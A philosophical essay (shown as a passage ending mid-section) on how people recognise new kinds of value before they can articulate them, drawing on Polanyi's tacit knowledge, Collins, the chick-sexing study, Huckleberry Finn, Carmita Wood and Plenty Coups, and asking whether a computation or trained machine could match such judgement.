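# Recognising new value before it can be put into words, and whether computation could do it

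## What it means to recognise a new value, and to compute it

People sometimes judge that a book, an idea or a way of living is good before they can say why, and before it ranks highly by any accepted standard. Critics usually call this ability taste. Philosophers have also treated it as a kind of tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not stated. The programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, defines taste as a sense, built from experience and intuition, of whether something is good or bad "without necessarily being able to explain why". Whether a machine could have taste is now a commercial question as well as a philosophical one. The designer Celine Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, reports that technology executives now call taste the skill that automation will leave to people. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that they are mistaken,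 because language models are already trained on critical writing and people's ratings of answers.

In an invented case, an editor at a small publishing house reads a manuscript by an unknown writer. Her house scores submissions on plot, consistent characters, clean prose, an identifiable readership, and likeness to some book that sold. The manuscript scores badly on all five. It has no plot, the narrator's name changes twice, and a third of it is household inventories. She accepts it. When her colleagues press her for a reason, the only one she can give is that she wants to read it again. Six years later, four other houses have published books full of inventories, critics write about them at length, and her own house has added a criterion to its scoring sheet.

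### What the editor may have done

Her success has several possible explanations, though it is natural to say that she recognised something. One explanation is that the book was already good when it reached her, and she detected that. In that case, the book would have been just as good, and she would have been just as right, even if every later editor had rejected it.

Another possibility is that she predicted what readers would come to like. Someone could do this while thinking the book worthless, just as a clothing buyer may stock a colour she can't stand. The prediction is correct if the book later sells and other writers imitate it, whatever its merit.

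She may also have helped to make the thing valuable. The fiction editor Gordon Lish is a real example. Nguyen, drawing on an essay by Carla Blumenkranz, describes how Lish cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length, turning him from a traditional writer into a minimalist. Lish also taught, and the critic Sven Birkerts soon complained about a whole school of writers in his manner. We can't easily separate what Lish saw in Carver's drafts from what he added to them. The invented editor changed her author's text less, but she published the book, and without it the other houses would have had nothing to follow.

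The editor may also have been lucky. Suppose 200 editors each accept one manuscript that fails every criterion, and one such book in twenty catches on for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement. About ten editors will look prescient. If all 200 try again, the expected number who succeed both times is only 0.5, so a second success is far better evidence of judgement than a first, provided somebody also counts the failures. But this calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the two attempts as independent, when an editor with one famous find gets more attention for her next.

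The editor's confidence won't settle the matter, because it would presumably feel the same in all four stories, even though Graydon Carter, who edited *Vanity Fair* for many years, wrote that confidence in his or her own judgement is all an editor has. A blind test might do better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a restaurant critic who tastes blindfolded, without knowing whose kitchen the food came from, and gets the same dish more than once so that others can check her consistency. She could discover that an unknown family restaurant makes a better steak than a celebrated one, whereas a critic who knows where she is eating will mostly repeat received opinion, however honest she is. By this measure the editor was better placed to judge the book than her followers were. She read it when its author was unknown, and they read it after she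 had backed it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Blinding has a limit here. Frank Lantz, in a reply that Alexander quotes but resists, holds that a work's meaning depends on the works before and around it. We can hide an author's name from a judge, but if we also hid the history of the novel, the judge would have nothing to compare the inventories with and couldn't see that they are new.

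The four stories can also overlap. She could have detected a real merit and then, by publishing the book, taught readers to like it.

### New by what measure

Perhaps the inventories were funny, and the house already liked humour but its scoring sheet left it out. The manuscript would then be a new instance of an old value. Perhaps everyone in publishing valued both candour and polish, but polish more, and reading the book led them to reverse the order, which would be a new ranking of old values. Or perhaps readers came to see the inventories themselves as a merit, when any earlier reader would have marked them as a fault, which would be a new standard.

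Arthur Danto's *The Artworld* (1964) gives a historical example of a new standard. As long as critics held that art imitates appearances, they could only accept post-impressionist paintings as inept art, or dismiss them as hoaxes or the equivalent of a madman's ravings. Van Gogh's potato eaters, for example, fared badly when judged as likenesses. Under the theory that replaced this one, the painters were creating new forms, as real as those older art had copied, and their distortions were deliberate and served that aim. Danto observes that people also began to stress features of long-accepted works that had not mattered before, and that curators moved masks and weapons from anthropological museums to art museums without having to remove anything already there.

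Danto also pictures the change as a grid, which the teaching notes *Arthur Danto, "The Artworld" (1964)* summarise. If a painting is either representational or not, and either expressionistic or not, there are four possible types. If a third feature starts to matter, there are eight, and every old painting now counts as having or lacking that feature, even if its painter never thought about it. Similarly, a reader who has learned to value inventories can go back to old novels and notice the inventories in them.

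Novel value means a way of being good that the standards accepted at the time either leave out or do not count as good. A new standard clearly fits this definition, but a new instance of an old value does not, even if the book is surprising. Changes in how values are ranked are harder to classify, because each value already counts for something and some reversals are only fashion. Alexander's example is Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie style, which was a height of American architecture in 1940 but out of favour by 1950. He thinks that was too soon for anyone to have exhausted it. He also points out that the *Iliad* would fail nearly every test that critics now apply to a new book. An editor who accepted a Homeric epic today would be recovering an old standard more than finding a new one, but her choice would still satisfy the definition, because novelty is judged against present standards.

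### Having no words for it

Articulating a value means stating what is good about a thing in terms that others could apply to new cases. An editor who says only "I wanted to read it again" hasn't done this, because a colleague couldn't use the remark to judge the next manuscript.

The editor may be silent only because nobody has put the value into words yet, and she could do it herself given a quiet week. She may never be able to, though a critic with a better vocabulary might. Or perhaps no one could, however long they had, a possibility that writers on tacit knowledge since Michael Polanyi have taken seriously. Lemmer-Webber's definition of taste covers all three cases, though they are quite different.

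A person's vocabulary can grow with practice. Nguyen describes how Josef Albers, who brought the Bauhaus design school's methods to Black Mountain College in North Carolina, had students criticise one another's work before he did, to train their perception and their ability to convey it at the same time. People can also get words from someone else, as the post-impressionists did in part from the critic Roger Fry, who wrote that they aimed "not at illusion but reality".

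If someone eventually puts into words what the editor saw, then it could have been put into words all along. But a critic's formula might fit the four imitators perfectly and still miss what held the editor's attention. One could test the formula by giving it to a stranger, along with fifty unread manuscripts, and comparing the stranger's choices with the editor's.

A value seems to be an obstacle for a machine only if nobody could put it into words. Even such a value may not be an obstacle, because a computer might run a procedure that no human could follow as a set of reasons.

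### What it is to compute something

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a method that leaves nothing to the judgement of whoever carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the traditional conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without error, produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

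The condition about insight does not by itself rule out machine taste, because it applies to the clerk who follows the steps and puts no limit on the quality of the result. A clerk who worked through a strong chess program by hand would win without needing to understand chess.

A mathematical function pairs each input with one output. It might pair every whole number with its square, or every manuscript with "accept" or "reject". A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input. Some functions are not computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all the programs in order. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no list, even an infinite one, can include every infinite decimal, so there are decimals whose digits no program prints, and functions of whole numbers that no program computes. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim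 that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, could work out anything a person could work out by a rote method.

This technical notion settles less about the editor than one might hope. Consider every possible manuscript of exactly 500,000 characters, using an alphabet of 100 symbols. There are

$$100^{500{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of them, an absurd number but a finite one. If each has a right verdict, given the literature that exists today, then a program consisting of one gigantic table would return it every time. The function is therefore computable, trivially, and nobody has the faintest idea how to write out the table. The harder question is whether anyone could find a program of manageable size that gives the right verdict on a strange manuscript before people have reached that verdict themselves.

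One way to search for such a program is to train a model. Engineers start with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, often billions. They convert a text into numbers and use the formula to compute a score from them. Where the score differs from a verdict people have already given, a training program changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over a very large set of examples. Nobody writes down what makes a book good. The finished model is still an algorithm, because a person with enough time could do all the arithmetic by hand.

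Nguyen finds that this description fits her own education as a designer uncomfortably well. As a teenager she scrolled through posters, magazine scans and websites until she could tell one style from another, and teachers and colleagues later corrected her work. But she doubts that the likeness is complete. She argues that people need far fewer examples and that they benefit from material that looks useless, as she did from 1990s Belgian fashion when her job was designing software.

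### Three claims about machines

The weakest claim is that a machine could match the editor's verdicts. Given the same submissions, it would by whatever means accept what a competent editor accepts, including the inventories. A stronger claim is that a machine could have the capacity to recognise value, so that it recognised for itself that the book was good. The strongest claim, reduction, is that recognising value is nothing more than carrying out a computation, so anything that carries out the right one recognises value, whatever it is made of.

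If reduction is true and someone can build a computer large enough to run the right program, that computer has the capacity. A machine with the capacity should match a good editor about as closely as good editors match each other. Neither implication holds in reverse, which people who argue about machine taste often forget.

The best-known argument against a claim like reduction is John Searle's, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He identifies the symbols only by their shape. With good enough rules, his answers to questions about a Chinese story are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the story. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for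 understanding. In a version for the editor's case, a clerk in the room receives manuscripts in a language she can't read, and the rulebook leads her to the slip marked "accept" whenever the editor would have accepted. She matches every verdict without knowing that the accepted book contains inventories.

Many philosophers and computer scientists reject the argument. The most common reply is that the clerk is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, does understand. Searle answers that she could memorise the rulebook and do everything in her head, and still understand nothing. His critics can say that this begs the question, because a person might contain a system whose understanding she doesn't share. Searle makes the same charge against them, because they insist that the system must understand.

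Even if Searle is right, his story of the room can't count against matching, because it assumes perfect matching. Nor does he deny that a machine could have the capacity. He writes in the same paper that "only a machine could think", because he regards brains as machines, and he sees no reason in principle why people couldn't give another machine the capacity to understand English or Chinese. He denies that they could do it when computation alone defines how the machine operates. A decade later, in the Scientific American article *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible for all anyone knew, but said that whether a program could be enough was a completely different question. Imagine a machine that reproduces whatever it is in brains that yields understanding, reads the manuscript and sees what is good about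 it. If Searle is right, reduction is false, but this machine still has the capacity and can still match the editor. Refuting reduction therefore does not refute the two weaker claims.

The Church-Turing thesis doesn't establish that a computer can simulate anything, so it can't be used to show that a computer could match the editor by simulating the editor's brain. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the thesis, it is about what people can calculate by rote and has no bearing on what brains do. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy is an open question that depends on the laws of physics.

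How much a machine would need also depends on what the editor did. If she only predicted what readers would like, the machine would only have to match her predictions. If she helped to make the book valuable, other people would also have to treat the machine's verdict as a reason to value the book. Whether a community would do that is a separate question.

### How three theories of value describe her

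Philosophers disagree about what makes a judgement of value correct, so they would describe the editor differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes a contrast that Christine Korsgaard draws about morality, which applies imperfectly to books. The realist holds that there are correct procedures for answering moral questions because there are independent truths for those procedures to track. On this view, the manuscript had its merit before anyone read it, and the editor either detected that merit or missed it.

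Constructivists reverse the order of explanation, holding that there are right answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, and that there are no facts about value independent of what suitably placed reasoners would endorse. In Sharon Street's version, which Schwartz and Velasco take as their starting point, a claim about what one ought to do or value is true if it follows from the practical point of view, roughly the standpoint of someone who already values things. On this account the editor can still make a discovery, as a mathematician does when she finds out what follows from axioms she already holds. The editor's other commitments supported her conclusion, and she reached it before anyone could lay out the steps.

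Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that when the editor calls the book good, she is mainly expressing an attitude rather than describing the book. The attitude is something like a settled approval that she is prepared to stand by and urge on others. Nguyen quotes, by way of Hannah Arendt, Immanuel Kant's remark that a person who makes a judgement of taste can only "woo the consent of everyone else". The remark fits this view, although Kant was not an expressivist. Expressivists can still say that the editor is right, which expresses their own approval of the book, and that her judgement is better or worse informed. On their view, the machine in the locked room could hand out the slip marked "accept" as reliably as she does, but it would not be calling anything good unless it also had attitudes of its own.

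## Tacit knowledge and the search for what is not yet known

An editor looking for a book that is good in some new way can't describe what she is looking for. If she could, she could add it to a scoring sheet and have an assistant look for it. This raises the questions of how she decides which manuscripts deserve a second reading, and how she would recognise the book she was looking for.

Plato raised this difficulty in the *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924). Socrates has rejected Meno's definitions of virtue and admits that he has none himself, but he wants to go on looking. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma: a man can't search for what he knows, because he already has it, and he can't search for what he doesn't know, because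 he doesn't know what to search for.

Socrates calls this a captious argument. He replies that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what we call learning is remembering. To support this, he questions a slave boy, who works out that a square drawn on the diagonal of another has twice its area.

Other replies don't require a belief in past lives. Teaching notes from the Wabash Center point out that "knowing what you're looking for" can mean knowing the question or knowing the answer. Someone who knows only the question has something to look for and a reason to look. The philosopher Gail Fine, whose book *The Possibility of Inquiry* is discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks Plato's own solution is similar. The boy relies on true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, such as that a square has four equal sides.

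These replies work best where people agree on how to check an answer. If someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, we can test each guess by multiplying and, with patience, eventually find 89 and 97. The editor wants to know whether any of these manuscripts is good in a new way, but she has no agreed test. The Wabash notes concede a similar difficulty for Socrates, since chemists have a standard procedure for finding out whether a liquid is an acid, but there may be none for finding out what justice is. When Socrates restated Meno's puzzle as a dilemma, he left out the question of how we would recognise what we were looking for, which is the question that troubles the editor.

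### Polanyi's answer

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, thought the paradox showed that we know more than we can say. Rekveld, in *more Meno*, reproduces the passage from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) where Polanyi argues this. All research starts from a problem, and to see a problem is to see something hidden. The scientist senses that certain facts belong together before she understands how they do. Her problem is good if that sense is true, and original if nobody else can see what she anticipates. The argument then runs:

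1. If all knowledge could be clearly stated, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. (Polanyi thinks the *Meno* proves this.)
2. People do recognise problems, and they make discoveries by solving them.
3. So people know some things, including important things, that they cannot tell.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, describes how such knowledge works. Someone who feels her way in the dark with a stick at first notices jerks against her palm. With practice, she feels the object at the far end of the stick instead. She still depends on the jerks, but attends *from* them *to* the object. Polanyi calls the clues the proximal term and the thing they reveal the distal term. We recognise a friend's face in the same way, from features we mostly couldn't list. If we turn our attention back to the clues, we can lose the whole. A word repeated often enough becomes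 mere noise, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play.

Polanyi held that scientific discovery is the same act, only slower and harder. His account fits the editor fairly well. She relied on the inventories, the changing name and her own wish to keep reading as clues to a book that held together. When her colleagues asked for reasons, they were asking her to look at the clues one at a time, and each was a fault when viewed that way.

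That description is plausible, but the argument from the *Meno* is weaker. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that one can escape Polanyi's version of the paradox without appealing to tacit knowing. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, agreed in *Discussion: The Meno Paradox* (1976). He rejected the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. The person factorising 8,633 is a counterexample, because she can state exactly what she wants and how she would recognise it, but she still has to find it. So knowledge that people can state is sometimes enough for a search. Where nobody has stated a test, as with the manuscript, something else must guide a successful searcher, but she or a colleague might later be able to put it into words.

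### Whether a sense of promise is knowledge

Many problems that seem promising lead nowhere, and they presumably felt much like the ones that worked. Polanyi acknowledges this when he describes intuition as an everyday skill for "scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". But a hunch that fails is not knowledge, because nobody can know something that is false. It would also be odd to call the successful hunches knowledge if nothing distinguished them from the failures when the scientist had them.

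Suppose a chemist follows 20 hunches and three lead to discoveries. If problems chosen at random would succeed one time in 20, her hunches have tripled her rate of success and are well worth having, even though she would have been wrong 17 times if she had claimed to know. If random choice would also have produced three discoveries, her hunches were worthless. Her memoirs would describe the same three discoveries in either case, so someone has to count the failures, as with the 200 editors, and also find out how often problems that nobody had a hunch about succeed. Psychologists can do this with small puzzles in a laboratory.

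This is a problem for Polanyi's conclusion that people *know* things they cannot tell. A successful search only needs guidance that is better than chance. The chemist's hunches would provide that without being knowledge, much as true beliefs were enough for the slave boy on Fine's reading. Polanyi could reply that he never equated knowledge with certainty, and that an act of tacit knowing is a claim about reality that may later be confirmed. That makes his conclusion easier to accept, but it no longer implies that the editor's sense of promise was reliable.

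Polanyi had better evidence that people can know what they cannot tell. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't identify them when questioned. According to Polanyi, a critic named Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it four years later. The subjects had learned a pattern they couldn't state, but the experimenters had chosen that pattern and could have written it down, so the result doesn't show that there is knowledge nobody can state.

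### Collins on what can't be written down

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Secrets are one example, though Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins they are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. A less obvious example comes from the 1970s, when Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone. One electrical lead had to be short, and people who copied a working laser made the lead short without knowing that its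 length mattered.

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that the laser illustrates tacit *knowledge*, since apparently nobody knew about the lead. The same doubt would apply to an editor who does well because she always reads manuscripts before their covering letters, but who has never suspected that the order matters.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi had given the rule for it. A rider who is tipping over by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ must steer into a curve whose radius satisfies

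$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

A cyclist moving at 5 metres per second and leaning by 5 degrees must steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, or about 117 metres at twice the speed. Nobody can work this out in time to stay upright, and Polanyi concluded that the rule is useless unless the rider knows it tacitly. Collins answers that a robot with faster reactions might ride by following the rule. Similarly, skilled typists slow down when they think about the keys, but a typing machine wouldn't. Collins attributes both limits to human bodies and brains rather than to the tasks.

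But a cyclist in a city has to do more than balance. She must judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way or looking for a parking space, and how much pushing in the other cyclists will tolerate. The answers vary between cities and change over the years. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. He thinks it belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and that individuals draw on it. He therefore sees no barrier in principle to a machine that balances, or to one that uses what people could have written down anyway, but he does see one to a machine that copes with traffic. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reports that Collins argued computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because no algorithm could capture the social knowledge involved. (Hubert Dreyfus had also ruled out computer drivers, on the ground that driving depends on human skills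 nobody could turn into instructions.)

This was wrong as a prediction about what machines would do, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Collins could still say that the cars' ability to follow traffic conventions comes from engineers and the behaviour of human drivers, and that it would become outdated if the conventions changed and nobody updated the cars. That may be true, but children also learn these conventions from other people.

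Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, rejects the idea of collective knowledge. He argues that Collins's evidence shows only facts about people interacting, which don't establish facts about a collective. If Turner is right, a machine that can't cope with traffic may have had too little of the right interaction with people, which is a practical problem rather than a barrier in principle.

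The editor presumably relied heavily on what Collins calls collective knowledge. She had learned from years among books and readers what novels are usually like, and without that she couldn't have seen that this one was different. Her approval is harder to explain this way. If the inventories satisfied a new standard, no society yet had that standard for her to draw on.

Thornton mainly objects that Collins ends up describing tasks instead of knowledge. On Collins's account, a robot that balances by formula makes a human cyclist's knowledge somewhat less tacit, even if she has never heard of the robot. That is a strange result if we want to know how she balances. It matters less if we want to know whether a machine could match the editor's verdicts, because that question is about the task. Even if a program chose the same manuscripts, that would not give the editor words for what she saw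 in them.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers don't want to feed male chicks, so hatcheries employ people to pick them out within hours of hatching. The sexer squeezes open the chick's vent, glances for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead, and drops the bird into one of two trays. Skilled sexers sort about 1,000 birds an hour. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (quoted in *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, The Last Word on Nothing).

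In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what expert chick sexers were seeing. Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals without working out how the males differed from the females. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference. The male bead was convex, and the female bead was flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this. None of the sexers they interviewed could remember seeing such a diagram in training, because they had learned on live birds while experts checked their work.

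Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a single sheet, which included a few drawings and took about a minute to read. They instructed readers to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A round swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male, and a pointed or flat one meant a female. Students and academics with no experience sorted the 18 pictures before and after reading the sheet, knowing that half were male. Five professionals sorted the same pictures.

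| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score if each type were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Novices who sorted the pictures twice without reading the sheet fell from 59% to 54.1%. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The picture-by-picture correlation between their scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

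These results don't show that a minute's reading beats decades of practice. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can press on the bead and watch it change shape. The professionals said they had reached about 99.4% on the job. The novices may also have had an advantage, because Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, and a fresh set would have been a stricter trial. They also didn't choose at random who would read the sheet, since everyone who read it came from one university and everyone who didn't came from another.

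The novices couldn't have done the job anyway, because nobody had taught them to handle the birds. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. At 89.8% accuracy, a novice would have owed the hatchery about 2.7 cents a bird.

Even so, the study is a problem for one of Polanyi's claims. He had written that the knowledge students gain by learning to identify diseases, rocks, plants and animals can't be put into words, "nor even conveyed by pictures". Chick sexing looks like that kind of skill, yet a page of words and drawings conveyed a good part of it. The sexers' inability to explain their skill was poor evidence that nobody else could. The sheet's omissions are mostly rare birds whose beads don't show the usual shape. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that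 sexers compare these birds with types they remember, and that an album of pictures would speed up the learning. The cockerel with "nothing there" may have been one of these rare birds.

Polanyi could fairly reply that the sheet is no use to anyone who can't already see that something is round like a ball. He held that people must always rely on tacit abilities to understand and apply what they are told, and the experiment doesn't contradict this. But nearly everybody can see roundness, so that ability isn't what distinguished Carlson from the novices.

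The study can't show that someone could write a similar sheet for new value. A chick's sex is a fixed fact, and when sexers disagreed about a bird, they could cut it open and look. The Japanese specialists who discovered the visible difference in the 1920s had found a new sign of a distinction that everyone already wanted to make. Biederman and Shiffrar also started with correctly labelled pictures and an expert whose accuracy was not in doubt.

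The editor's colleagues had nothing like this when the manuscript arrived. Six years later, with four other publishers' books and plenty of criticism to draw on, somebody could probably write a useful page on how to recognise a good inventory novel, but by then other people would have accepted the standard. A publisher that relied on the page might also reject the next strange manuscript because it had no inventories.

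### From unstated to beyond any mechanism

Other people could state a good part of what the chick sexers knew but couldn't put into words themselves. Polanyi sometimes makes the stronger claim that nobody could ever put a piece of tacit knowledge into words, but his account of attention doesn't require it. In a 1962 article, he wrote that we can tell what we attend to, and that we may be ignorant of the things we rely on while attending to something else. Another person might still attend to those things directly, as Biederman and Shiffrar did.

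A mechanism might carry knowledge that no human being could ever state. Ruling this out would require the further premise that a mechanism can do only what somebody has first spelled out. Polanyi relies on something close to this premise when he dismisses the idea that computers could generate thought. He says the idea assumes that mental processes consist of explicitly identifiable performances, which a computer could then reproduce. That was a reasonable worry about programs whose rules people wrote by hand. But a sieve, in Collins's example, sorts stones by size without anyone stating a rule for it. Polanyi's favourite case of knowledge we can't tell was our ability to recognise one face among a million. Many phones now recognise their owners' faces, using programs that engineers trained on photographs, and nobody had to write down what makes each face distinctive.

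Polanyi's separate objection was that a human mind lives and works in a human body, so he would refuse to ascribe thought or feeling to a machine "however perfectly it would reproduce the outward actions of mental processes". Like Searle's argument, this doesn't rule out a machine that only matches the editor's verdicts. Anyone who thinks no machine could do even that needs to identify something in her judgement that a mechanism couldn't reproduce. Her inability to give reasons isn't enough, because Polanyi's readers couldn't explain how they recognised a face either.

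## Valuing something before having the concept for it

The chick sexers couldn't explain how they told the birds apart, but they had the words "male" and "female" and knew which birds they wanted. Someone who responds to a new value may have no principle that supports her response, or no word for what she is responding to. In an extreme case, the way of life that would give such a word meaning may not exist yet. Philosophers have written at length about three people in positions like these: a boy in a novel, an administrative assistant at Cornell University, and a chief of the Crow people.

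### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) follows a white boy and Jim, who has escaped from slavery, down the Mississippi on a raft. As they near the free state of Illinois, Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and have somebody steal them if their owner refuses to sell. This horrifies Huck. He believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and goes back to the raft believing he has done wrong out of weakness.

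Bennett (1974) points out in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that all the reasons in this episode are on one side. Huck's conscience supplies arguments about property and about what he owes Miss Watson. He has nothing to set against them except that Jim's thanks make him feel sick and slow his paddling. Bennett calls this sympathy, his term for every sort of fellow-feeling, and distinguishes it from a judgement about what one ought to do. Huck never considers that a person can't be owned and therefore can't be stolen. He decides that morality is too much trouble and that from now on he will do whatever is handiest.

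If that is all that happened, Huck didn't recognise anything, and his soft-heartedness just happened to lead him to the right act. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, gives him more credit, in a reading that depends on what makes a right action accidental. Immanuel Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. An honest grocer would charge the same, but Kant's grocer does it for a reason unrelated to what makes the prices fair. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so ends up reading a fine novel.

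Wanting to do the right thing doesn't remove the accident. Arpaly imagines an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew, and who therefore spares a Jewish woman he would like to kill. He acts on principle and gets the right answer, but her ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong. Arpaly's argument about Huck then runs:

1. A person deserves praise for a right action if he does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not he knows that they do.
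2. What makes it right to help Jim is that Jim is a person.
3. Talking and travelling with Jim has given Huck the impression, which he never examines, that Jim is a person like himself. (He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in his society.)
4. Huck's reluctance to betray Jim comes largely from this impression.
5. So Huck deserves praise, although he believes that he is doing wrong.

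*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes this approach as lowering the cognitive bar. Huck must respond to the features that matter and care about them, but he needn't think of them as reasons. The paper's own proposal requires slightly more. Huck feels Jim's situation pulling him towards helping, and feeling that pull is a way of appreciating a reason without believing that it is one. Either version would explain how the editor could have recognised the merit of her manuscript even though all her principles counted against it.

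The example depends on Huck really responding to Jim's personhood, and Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks the end of the novel makes this hard to believe. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from the cabin where he is locked up, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape modelled on adventure stories. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, spiders and snakes. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. Clarke also notices that on the raft Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children but expresses no sympathy for the children.

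Arpaly could reply that people perceive things in one setting and miss them in another, or that Huck was responding to Jim's friendship, which is also a good reason not to betray him. But each of these adjustments makes the story look less like a clear case of recognising that slavery is wrong.

Jim already knew that he and his family should be free, and he planned to get help from an abolitionist, so the value wasn't new. Only Huck and the people who had taught him lacked the principle. A value can therefore be new by the standards of a Missouri town even if a man who lives there already holds it.

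### Carmita Wood

Carmita Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell in 1966. Five years later a promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and suggestively jiggled his hand in his pocket where she could see it. By 1974 she had chronic pain in her arm that several doctors couldn't relieve. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned. When an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had quit, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and he refused her unemployment benefits. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) takes these details from published histories.

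In 1975 Wood took her story to Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every member had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it. They needed a name for what had happened to them so that they could advertise the meeting, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her central example of *hermeneutical injustice*. People suffer this when they can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, partly because their group has had too little say in forming the ideas their society uses to interpret itself. On this account, none of the concepts Wood had fit her experience well. She could have told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that word also covers trivial discomforts, such as sitting in a draught.

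Wood responded to a wrong, so hers is a case of new *disvalue*, though the question about recognition is the same. Fricker thinks the missing concept hid the wrong even from Wood. Clanchy cites several critics who find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group, which would be an odd choice for someone who thought her trouble was purely private.

 

If the critics are right, Wood knew she was being wronged but lacked a way to make an official see it.

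The group that met in 1975 noticed a wrong that already existed. The women recognised the professor's conduct from their own lives before anyone had named it. The name let the next woman explain herself in two words, and it let people who had never met the professor apply those words to other men. Articulating a value requires words that can be used in this way.

Clanchy reports a remedy from Fricker that would also suit the editor's colleagues. A good listener notices when someone is struggling to explain something, considers whether the available concepts are inadequate, and adjusts how much to believe the speaker. This seems right as a courtesy, but people may also struggle because they have nothing to say, so the official would have learned more by asking other women at Cornell.

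### Plenty Coups

Huck and Wood each had the thing they were responding to in front of them, but Plenty Coups, the Crow chief in Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*, did not. Charles Taylor reviews the book in *A Different Kind of Courage* (2007). The Crow of the western United States lived by hunting buffalo and fighting for their hunting territory. A warrior won honour by counting coups, most notably by planting a stick before the enemy and defending that line to the death. Near the end of the nineteenth century the Crow had to give all this up and move onto a reservation. "After this nothing happened," Plenty Coups said when he described the change decades later.

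Lear takes the remark almost literally. After the last buffalo has died, someone can still order a buffalo burger, though he can't have one, but if restaurants no longer exist, he can't even order. The Crow were in the second position because, without intertribal war, nothing a man did with a stick could count as a coup. They also lost their standard for being brave, being a chief, or bringing up a son well.

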